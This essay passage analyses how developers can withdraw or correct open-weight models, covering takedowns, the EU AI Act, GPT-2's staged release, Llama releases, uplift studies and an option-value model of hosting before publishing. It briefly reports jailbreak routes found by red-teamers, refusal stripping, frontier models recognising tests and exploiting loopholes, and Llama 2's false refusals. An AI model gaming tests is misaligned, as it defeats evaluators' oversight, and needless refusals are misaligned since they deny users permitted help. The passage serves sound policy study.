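The NTIA expects takedown requests to work better for models that are large or heavily used, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If Meta found a serious fault in Llama 3.1 405B and the main cloud companies agreed to stop serving it, many users could no longer use it even if they still had the file, because few people can run a model that large at home. A developer would not have this option with a small model that runs on a laptop.

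Hosts can also do much of what a developer does with its own hosted models, such as limiting how many requests a customer sends, watching for signs of misuse and closing accounts. But they have to be willing to do so, and a host earns money from a model as long as people use it. DeepInfra's *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5* still advertised that model in September 2025, a year after the original page had gone. A host that rents out bare machines, on which customers install whatever they like, may not know which models they run.

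The protection that size provides weakens over time. Meta published an 8-bit version of the 405B model that fits on a single server, as Willison noted. Meta also changed its licence to let developers use the model's answers to improve other models. Both steps made the model more useful but harder to withdraw. Models distilled from it can keep some of its abilities after every host has switched it off.

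A developer can prepare for a recall by collecting contact details from the people who download its model. Meta (2024) asks for this information before people download Llama 3.1 405B from its official page, so it could send them a warning. The list doesn't include anyone who got the model from a friend, a torrent or an unofficial copy, and these are the people a developer would most want to reach if it feared deliberate misuse. The list could still be quite valuable for an ordinary fault in a model used by hospitals and law firms.

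### What the EU can ask a provider to do

Governments can pressure the same companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that American export controls can still reduce risk after weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Such controls had a far greater effect on Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off worldwide.

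Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that looks like a true recall. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, if the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (a risk on the scale of the whole EU market or society) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

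A "request" under the Act appears to be binding on the provider. Recital 164, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes such requests as a way of enforcing a provider's obligations and gives the provider procedural rights as a safeguard. Lawmakers probably wouldn't have added those rights if providers were free to decline.

What the Article 93 power could achieve depends partly on how the Act defines withdrawal and recall. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. These definitions cover AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models, so regulators would have to work out what they mean for a file of weights. Both definitions also depend on a measure's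 aim, not its success, so a provider could probably comply by deleting the official download, asking hubs and hosts to delete their copies, and telling known users to stop, even if thousands of copies survived.

The European Commission explains that the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether paid or free, and wherever the provider is based. However, Article 93 addresses only providers and does not mention people who already hold copies. A request about a hosted model could end its use in Europe, because the provider can switch it off. For an open-weight model, a request could end official distribution and might persuade large hosts to drop the model to avoid a dispute with the regulator. It would not make private users delete their copies, especially users outside the EU.

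### Repairs that users have to install

A developer that publishes a corrected version may not reach people who have the old one, and those who have tested or fine-tuned the old weights have reason to keep them.

Others prefer the faulty version. During the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, a commenter in julien-c's thread predicted that fewer people would upgrade if later versions had a mandatory filter against sexual images. A provider can replace a hosted model whether or not users like the change, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model has to persuade each user that the correction is an improvement, which is difficult when the user enjoys the fault.

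The download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit this prediction. Its community page calls the models there "legacy deprecated", but people and programs kept downloading version 1.5 in large numbers. They may have had other reasons, such as tools built for that version. The figures are also a poor measure of use, because a download counter cannot distinguish a hundred people from one program that fetches the file a hundred times, and it misses everyone who saved a copy years ago and still runs it. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to guess how much an old version is still used, whereas developers of hosted models can count the requests to it.

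A developer can also publish a filter that works alongside the model. With Llama 3.1, Meta offered Llama Guard 3 as a separate download, which *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes* lists alongside the main models. Llama Guard is itself a language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. A firm that has fine-tuned Llama can install a better filter without repeating its fine-tuning, as it would have to do with new weights.

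In guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to maintain controls that they can update quickly, including filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because retraining and redistributing weights may take longer than new threats take to appear. Safeguards run by the developer, in the companies' words, "are no longer universally enforceable", so the work passes to whoever runs the model. A student running the model on a laptop will probably do none of it, while a bank with a security department can do it well, and may do it better than the developer because it knows its own customers.

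Because users can remove trained refusals, even a correction that they install may not last.

Derived models make repair harder still. Toh and Jain observe that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them modified or merged versions of comparatively few original releases. If an original has a fault, models derived from it may have the same fault, and their makers may have lost interest or may not know which original they started from. The developer's safety tests of the original are also weak evidence about a model that someone has since retrained. When other programs contain old copies of a software company's code, the company can at least offer a small patch, but nobody has an equally simple way to fix a model that others have retrained for other purposes.

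### Learning about faults without logs

Toh and Jain describe unrestricted open-weight release as having no feedback path to the developer. If they mean automatic feedback, they are right. A downloaded model sends no record of its conversations back, and a developer that added such reporting would have to rely on users not to remove it. But developers do learn about faults from people who study the models and publish what they find.

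After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it lacked a toxicity test, OctoAI, which was already hosting the model, ran one and published the results. Bengio and colleagues expect such outside work to make it more likely that someone finds a harmful flaw, but they do not think anyone can count on it. Thousands of people may download a model without any of them testing it for that flaw.

With open weights, outside researchers can examine the model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and publish results without the developer's permission, all of which are difficult through an API. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, researchers could have asked the old and new versions the same question thousands of times, measured the flattery, and looked for its origin in the weights. They might well have explained the fault better than OpenAI did in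 its first assessment.

Researchers cannot easily learn how people use a downloaded model. They can establish in a laboratory that it flatters its users, but they need usage data to tell whether people ask it for help with a poem or, like many ChatGPT users, for deeply personal advice. Surveys and conversations shared by volunteers can provide some of this data, but people who are ashamed of what they ask, or who break the law, are unlikely to volunteer.

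This gap is most serious for deliberate misuse. If the studio behind the invented dating personas had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no accounts to connect. It might have learned of the scheme from a victim, a journalist or the police, or never. A developer that hears of no misuse of its open-weight model therefore has much weaker evidence of safety than a company that has searched its logs and found none, although such a search can also miss misuse.

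People who want to exploit a fault can also learn from public research. When a provider learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model, it can often install a fix before the details become widely known. The developer of an open-weight model has to announce the fault to warn users, and Microsoft and Nvidia caution that adversaries may act on the same information. Users who do not update stay exposed to a publicly known weakness. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, whose providers watch more closely for such probing.

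Good research takes time, and the NTIA warned in its report that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after they are released. Researchers who find a dangerous ability in a released model can help the developer decide what to do with its next one, but the developer can no longer choose who gets the weights they studied.

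## Whether the releases from LLaMA to Llama 3.1 405B count as iterative deployment

Meta released four rounds of Llama models between February 2023 and July 2024. A developer that publishes a model, learns from it and publishes a better one could reasonably call this iterative deployment, even if it can't fix the copies already in circulation. But people use the term for three different practices, and Meta's releases fit some of them much better than others.

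A developer learns across generations when it finds out what goes wrong as people use one model and builds the next one accordingly. OpenAI's 2025 statement described this kind of learning. The developer needs good information about the old model but doesn't need control over it.

In a staged release, the developer opens access to one model or model family in steps and assesses each step before taking the next. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes the gaps between steps as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. She adds that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months, or sometimes years.

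A release is correctable if the developer can change or withdraw the model that people are already using. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API partly to keep this ability. Solaiman points out that a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts, but that restricting who may download a model is unreliable because users can share the weights.

A developer can do any one of these without the others. A company might release each model to everyone at once and still learn a great deal from complaints before building the next. A staged release works only if the developer can prevent access to the later stages until it is ready. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting the model before publishing its weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

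A staged release also differs from ordinary product succession, though the two are easy to confuse. In a staged release, the developer already has the next version, or could have it soon, and is willing to delay it if the assessment goes badly. Phone makers put out a new model every year, but they don't hold back next year's phone to see how this year's affects people.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

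OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known staged release of a language model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI built the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February. The versions with 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion weights followed in May, August and November. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It expected the larger versions to be more useful for these purposes because they wrote more coherently, so it used what it learned from the smaller ones to decide whether to release the larger ones.

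OpenAI gave four academic partners access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

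In August, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

OpenAI's November results were mixed. People gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but Middlebury's researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

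OpenAI published the full weights anyway. It was more willing to do so because the gain in credibility was small, and withholding the model was achieving less as other developers caught up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could.

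OpenAI also said that it was keeping to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release. This reason is slightly awkward because it favours publishing the last model almost regardless of the assessments' results. The search for misuse was also limited. Solaiman and colleagues concede that monitoring forums tells a developer little about skilled groups, such as state-backed ones, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Even so, OpenAI had delayed its largest model for nine months, studied it with outsiders and said in advance what might change its mind.

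OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as downloadable weights, which it could not recall. If the Middlebury findings had alarmed OpenAI in November, it could have withheld the largest version, but the three smaller ones were already in circulation.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In 2019 many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but doubted the fanfare was justified. The institute had itself released its language model Grover in stages.

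In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. It cited GPT-2 as an example of practising for AGI with "outsized caution". It linked that approach to its old expectation of a single leap and contrasted it with iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was the second author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said none of this caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

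The 2019 report supports Brundage's account of the method. It describes the staggered releases as a way to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones, which is close to how OpenAI defines iterative deployment today. On the motive, OpenAI has a better case than Brundage allows. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeds in building AGI will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. GPT-2 was practice for AGI in that sense, but people can practice for AGI without expecting it to arrive in one leap, so Clark's remark does not refute Brundage.

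Brundage was more concerned about the lesson OpenAI might draw for future models. He thought the 2025 statement set up a burden of proof under which a developer keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. His concern is reasonable. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2's small versions before it released the large one, but that doesn't show that checking was a mistake. An immediate full release would probably have done little harm either, since GPT-2 often drifted into nonsense after a few paragraphs, but OpenAI knew much less in February than in November about how people would use it.

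OpenAI had described GPT-2 differently a year before the dispute, when it told the NTIA in a 2024 comment that it had repeatedly seen the "incredible benefits" of iterative deployment "across both product releases and weight releases". Its weight releases at that time included GPT-2; CLIP, which matches images with text; and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

The claim about weight releases is fair if iterative deployment means staged release or learning from one generation of models to the next, since a developer can do both with downloadable weights. However, the benefits that the comment attributes to open weights in general, such as academic research, local use and creative modification, come from having the weights and would be much the same if a developer published everything at once. Only the account of GPT-2 describes a developer using evidence from one weight release to inform the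 next.

### LLaMA in February 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered all four sizes at once, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion version could run on a single graphics chip and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it was less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI had released small versions of GPT-2 first as a precaution, but Meta's second-smallest model already outperformed GPT-3, which OpenAI had chosen to keep behind an API.

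Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a contribution to open science that would help researchers without large computing resources. Meta also argued on safety grounds, in a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, that few people could study large language models closely and that this had held back research on making them more robust and reducing bias, toxicity and misinformation. This argument relies on outsiders to do much of the learning from one generation of models to the next.

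Meta (2023) reviewed applications for access to LLaMA case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Applicants could come from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta also published tests of the models' biases and toxicity, which were useful for researchers but modest compared with what it did for later models.

Case-by-case access could have become the first step of a staged release. Meta could have studied how a few hundred researchers used the model and then decided whether to give others access. But the weights leaked within a week, before anyone could have learned much.

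### Llama 2 in July 2023

Five months later, Meta released Llama 2 to the public for research and commercial use. It came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each also available in a form trained for conversation, called Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) expected an open release to benefit society if done safely. They hoped other researchers would reproduce their methods and improve the models' safety, and noted that other companies would not need to repeat the expensive training.

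Before the release, more than 350 people red-teamed the models, which means they attacked them to find their faults. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, and they tried to get the models to help with crimes such as human trafficking. Separate tests checked whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper calls the findings from these tests marginal, and Meta says it mitigated them.

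The red-teamers found, for example, that early versions refused a dangerous request and then answered it anyway, and that asking for a song or poem often got around a refusal. Meta used such conversations to train the next internal version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of successful attacks per red-teamer per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. This was a correction loop, but Meta completed it before releasing the weights to the public.

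Touvron and colleagues justify this early testing by arguing that studying use after the fact is not enough to identify a model's risks, because even very rare failures can cause noticeable problems. Early testing makes particular sense for a developer that cannot repair the copies people download. They also warn that testing had been in English and could not cover every situation, and they ask developers to test their own applications before launching them. So some of the responsibility for finding faults passed from Meta to the people who would build on the model.

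Meta had also trained a version with 34 billion weights, but it delayed the release because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. This decision comes closest to a staged release of any in the series up to 2024. But Meta was not using the delay to see how the public handled the other sizes, and it had already released a model twice as large. The delay was a safety check on one product, of the kind any careful company should have whether or not it releases in stages.

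Touvron and colleagues attribute some changes to red-teaming, but the red-teamers worked for Meta, so these changes are not evidence that Meta learned from the use of LLaMA. Meta did add a conversational version, and they observe that earlier open models could not replace products such as ChatGPT. This was a lesson about what people wanted, but Meta could have learned it from ChatGPT's success alone.

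### What Meta learned from Llama 2

Llama 3 followed in April 2024, nine months after Llama 2, with versions of 8 and 70 billion weights that anyone could download after accepting Meta's licence. By then Meta had better evidence about how Llama 2 behaved, and in two areas a lesson can be traced from one generation to the next.

The first concerns Llama 2-Chat, which sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained an alarming word such as "bomb". Touvron and colleagues found that these false refusals were rare in ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but much more common in a set of 210 deliberately misleading ones, such as a question about how to make a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Developers who used the model complained, and Meta wrote in its model card for Llama 3 that it had listened to them and made the new model less likely to refuse harmless prompts.

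According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept the safety approach from Llama 2 and added "borderline" examples, which resemble dangerous requests but should get a helpful answer. In one, a user asks how to steal the spotlight from a best friend who always acts like the main character. Meta then measured both how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it refused safe requests, since a model that refuses everything would never give an unsafe answer.

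This is a documented case of Meta learning from an open-weight model's users without needing access to their conversations. But a company that relies on complaints will tend to hear that its model is too cautious, because a developer whose app refuses a harmless question has good reason to complain, while someone who got help with a fraud does not.

The other lesson concerns computer security. In December 2023, five months after the release of Llama 2, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models suggested vulnerable code in 30% of test cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks. Meta extended these tests of released models and used them to check its later Llama 3 models.

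*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 405B still suggested insecure code despite the check, about 31% of the time when completing a program and about 39% when following an instruction to write one. The old average covers several families of models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest much progress. Larger models tend to write more capable but more insecure code. Meta published a separate filter, Code Shield, to catch the mistakes, and left it to developers to install.

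### Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024

Llama 3.1 405B came out on July 23, 2024, three months after the first Llama 3 models. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it.

Meta published two smaller models in April and a much larger one in July, a sequence that resembles the release of GPT-2. Meta had said in April that its largest model was still in training, so the gap mostly reflects how long the model took to finish. Meta may well have learned something from the April release, and it would presumably have held back the large model after a disaster, but it had not announced that the large model's release would depend on an assessment of the smaller models' effects.

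Meta extensively tested the 405B model itself. The tests most relevant to an irreversible release were studies of uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond existing tools such as web search. A developer that finds no uplift has some reason to think that publishing the model will add little risk.

For the cyber study, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network and finding a weakness to exploiting it and gaining greater control, and how long each phase took.

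| Group | Change in phases completed with the model | Change in time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | About 9 minutes 12 seconds less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | About 1 minute 44 seconds less |

Neither group's completion rate changed by a statistically significant amount, so the differences could easily have arisen by chance. No novice completed all the phases, even with the model's help. One expert found the AI as bad at these challenges as he or she was.

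The finding of "no uplift" is limited because the volunteers' success varied so much that, according to Wan and colleagues, the study could detect only large effects. If the model helps novices complete 22% more phases, that would matter, but this study could not have distinguished such a benefit from luck. Everyone used the model in the second session, so they may have improved through practice, which would exaggerate the model's value. But some had meetings to get to by then, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the researchers complete output, which may have had the opposite effect. Having half the volunteers start with the model would have separated its help from the effect of practice.

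The study of chemical and biological weapons had a better design because it compared separate groups. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, covering how they would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of preloaded scientific papers.

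Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds, to reduce differences between scorers. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for the 70B or 405B model separately, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

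Meta says it calculated in advance how many participants it would need. But its description of the study gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders can't work out how large an effect the study might have missed. A written plan is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a team may write a good plan and fail in the laboratory.

Meta also tested how the models performed without human help. In a simulated ransomware attack, they found network services and open ports efficiently but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. In a phishing test, four human graders gave the 405B model an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, slightly below the 2.90 they gave GPT-4 Turbo, a hosted model. For this test Meta used versions of Llama that it had not trained to refuse, which is sensible because users of an open-weight model can remove the refusals. Wan and colleagues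 concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than models already available to the public.

This judgement about marginal risk seems sound for the model as Meta tested it in 2024. But the same weights can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who fine-tune the model, or build it into a system that plans and uses tools, might succeed where the researchers' simple set-up failed. OpenAI had argued four months earlier that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of such modifications. Meta's weapons study covered part of that range by including search tools and a scientific library, but in describing the study Meta mentions no version fine-tuned to help with weapons.

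### The releases compared

The table compares GPT-2 with Meta's releases.

| Release | Learning across generations | Staged release | Correctable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Yes, from each size to the next | Yes, with studies between four stages | No |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | First of its line | No, though Meta selected the users | No |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Little evidence of lessons from the use of LLaMA | Only in the delay of the 34B model | No |
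| Llama 3, April 2024 | Yes, on refusals and security tests | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Yes, but mostly lessons from Llama 2 | Doubtful, since the model was still in training in April | No |

The Llama series counts as iterative deployment if learning across generations is enough, and the case is stronger from Llama 3 onwards. Unlike GPT-2, it was not a staged release. Meta could never correct copies that others were running, although it could change the Llama 3 models behind its own assistant, Meta AI. Meta may also have learned a good deal from that assistant about how people use its models, in which case some of the learning credited to open release would come from hosting.

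How much a developer can learn between releases depends on how large the steps are. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He questioned whether OpenAI's models met this condition. OpenAI released the sizes of GPT-2 about three months apart, each with two to three times as many weights as the one before. Meta also took three months to go from 70 billion to 405 billion weights, nearly a sixfold increase.

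A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. A language model judged 24% of Llama 3 70B's phishing attempts successful, but only 14% of the 405B model's. Still, a developer cannot know in advance which abilities will grow with size, and three months gives outsiders little time to study one model and influence the next. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects can take months or years, which suggests that many lessons from the April models would have come after July.

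Lessons that come late can still improve later models. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), the Llama 3 family continued to version 3.3 and ranged from 1 to 405 billion weights. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again publishing the weights of smaller models while a larger one was still in training.

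## When to take a step that cannot be undone

Meta had full control of a Llama model only until it published the weights, because it could not correct the copies that other people were running. A developer that has not yet published a model's weights can do so at once, or it can host the model and decide later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can open a hosted model at any time but can never close an open-weight one. This asymmetry is a reason for caution, but it can't settle the matter alone, because waiting has drawbacks too and a developer that insisted on certainty would never publish anything. Economists thinking about forests in the 1970s worked out how to weigh such choices.

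### What economists learned from forests

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as if they were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner might estimate the average benefit of the road and of the trees, and pick the larger. Henry proved that planners who work this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

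A planner who leaves trees standing this year can still cut them down next year, and by then may know more about what they are worth. If the trees are gone, that knowledge is useless. The benefit of keeping the decision open until more is known is called option value.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through a case with numbers. A forest can be preserved or turned into farmland. Preserving it throughout yields 320 if the forest proves very valuable, for example because of genetic information in its species, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and farming it later yields 140 either way. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that commits itself to preservation for ever can expect

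(320 + 60) / 2 = 190.

A government that waits, finds out what the forest is worth and then chooses can expect

(320 + 140) / 2 = 230.

The option value is the difference, 40. Clearing the forest immediately is the best choice only if it is worth more than 230, whereas under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the threshold would be only 190.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let θ stand for whatever is still unknown, B(0, θ) for the later benefit of leaving the land alone, and B(1, θ) for the later benefit of developing it. If the land is still untouched when the second period begins, the option value is

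E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over everything that θ might turn out to be. The part before the minus sign is what people can expect if they learn θ and then choose, and the part after it is what they can expect if they have to choose on averages. The difference is never negative, since people who know more can always make the choice they would have made in ignorance.

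Waiting is useful only if people learn from it, as Fisher emphasises, and can still act on what they learn. A developer gains little by hosting a model for six months without keeping logs, or by committing to release it on a fixed date regardless of what it finds, as OpenAI came fairly close to doing with the last stage of GPT-2's release.

Option value matters more in some cases than in others. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. It mattered a great deal in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the cost they attached to committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of the total they were willing to pay.

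### Hosting first or publishing at once

Some guidance for AI developers recommends waiting before publishing a model's weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a policy in which a developer first offers a model through an API, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A simple example with two equal periods, say a year each, can show when this policy is better than publishing the weights immediately.

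Suppose a hosted model is worth b to the world in each period, and publishing its weights adds g through research, privacy and competition. The model is harmful with probability p, in which case it does L of harm in each period people use it. If the developer hosts the model for the first period, it discovers any harm with probability q and withdraws the model. If it discovers none, it publishes the weights for the second period.

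A developer that publishes at once can expect

2(b + g) − 2pL.

A developer that hosts first can expect b − pL in the first period. In the second it can expect

(1 − pq)(b + g) − p(1 − q)L,

because it keeps the benefits unless it has withdrawn the model, and suffers the loss only if the model is harmful and the harm went unnoticed. Adding the two periods and subtracting the value of publishing at once leaves

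pq(L − b − g) − g.

Hosting first is therefore better when

pq(L − b − g) > g.

The left side is the probability that the model is harmful and that hosting reveals it, multiplied by the loss the world avoids in the second period if nobody is using a harmful model. The right side is the benefit of openness lost by waiting one period.

Let b = 10, g = 4, p = 0.05 and L = 200. The condition becomes 9.3q > 4, so hosting first is better if its chance of revealing the harm is above about 43%. If L is 60, the condition becomes 2.3q > 4, which no probability can satisfy, so the developer should publish at once even if hosting would be certain to reveal the harm.

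| Policy | Expected value if L = 200 | Expected value if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 8.00 | 22.00 |
| Host first, q = 0 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
| Host first, q = 0.5 | 8.65 | 19.15 |
| Host first, q = 1 | 13.30 | 20.30 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p for any model. But the example shows that the answer can depend more on the size of the harm than on the quality of the monitoring, much as in the Costa Rican forests. With the other values unchanged, waiting is justified only if L exceeds 94, even with perfect detection.

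### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes the same loss in the first period whether the model is hosted or open. This favours publishing at once, because it ignores how a provider can reduce the loss from a hosted model by banning abusers, filtering requests and withdrawing a faulty version. OpenAI took only about five days to remove the flattering version of GPT-4o. Suppose hosting halves the loss in the first period. With L = 200, this saves 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than the 4 lost by waiting, so hosting first is better even if the developer learns nothing. With L = 60, hosting saves 1.5 and perfect detection saves another 2.3. The total of 3.8 is slightly less than 4, so publishing at once is still slightly better.

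Counting only two periods also favours publishing at once, because people may use downloaded weights for many years, as they have with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With two later periods instead of one, early discovery saves twice as much, while the loss from waiting stays the same. Hosting first is then better even with L = 60, if q is above about 0.87.

Other assumptions in the formula favour waiting. It treats publication as completely irreversible, but the OECD notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a forest can regrow on cleared land even if it is never quite the same. An incomplete recall may likewise prevent much of the later loss from a chatbot that encourages self-harm, though not from a model that can help one expert make a virus. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a developer withdraws a harmless model and everyone loses its benefits.

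Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the decision-maker will count everyone's gains and losses. A company gets much of the publicity and goodwill from a popular open-weight model, while other people bear most of the harm. If the company counts only its own losses, its L is much smaller than the world's, and it will release the weights sooner than it should.

### Harms that a hosted period misses

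Hundreds of millions of people encountered GPT-4o's flattery within days, so a fault like that is very likely to show up while a model is hosted. Other harms may be far less likely to show up during that time.

Developers sometimes try out a smaller version of the model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A small version can reveal only the faults that it shares with the large one. If it's too weak to give useful help with a virus, people can use it for a year without learning whether the large version could. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with model size. A developer that removes the refusals from a small model and finds little to worry about may therefore be too optimistic about the large one.

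Even when the developer hosts the same model it plans to publish, its customers use that model with the refusals and filters in place. After publication, a professional team can strip the refusals and share the result, which people with no technical skill can then download. The developer learns little about this stripped version from months of hosting. It has to make one itself and test it, which it can do without customers. The model may also behave differently under test, since, according to the framework, frontier models increasingly recognise test settings and exploit loopholes in them.

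People may discover some of a model's abilities only years after its release. The published weights don't change, but people keep improving the tools around them, such as search, software that lets the model act over many steps, and methods of further training. If a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, a user can later supply it through a search tool. The framework uses R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get past the model's safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Under the framework, developers should test again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes, but they can't withdraw a published model if the new test has a bad result.

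How reassuring a quiet year should be depends on q. If the developer hosts the model and finds no harm, the probability that the model is harmful falls from p to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.05, it falls from 5% to about 0.5% if q = 0.9, but only to about 4.5% if q = 0.1. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That absence is some evidence of safety, because a disaster would have been more likely if the models were dangerous. But it is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has yet brought out, and weaker still about the next, more capable model.

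A developer worried about late discoveries could keep hosting. Suppose that a harmful ability, with the same values of p and L = 200, appears only after five years and that the developer notices it at once. By then the world has given up 5 × 4 = 20 in benefits from openness. It saves 0.05 × 186 = 9.3 in each later year, so the savings make up for the lost benefits if people would otherwise have used the harmful model for a little over two more years. The saving is smaller for an everyday fault, because most people would have moved on to newer models by then, but someone who wanted the harmful ability would have no reason to switch.

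Developers of open-weight models can also learn from other companies' hosted models. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that hosted models are about six months ahead of open ones and can give warning of the dangers open ones will bring. If that's right, a developer already knows something about p before it starts, and it learns less from hosting its own model. But the warning is about what models with a given ability can do, and a particular model may have faults of its own.

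### The lasting costs of holding back

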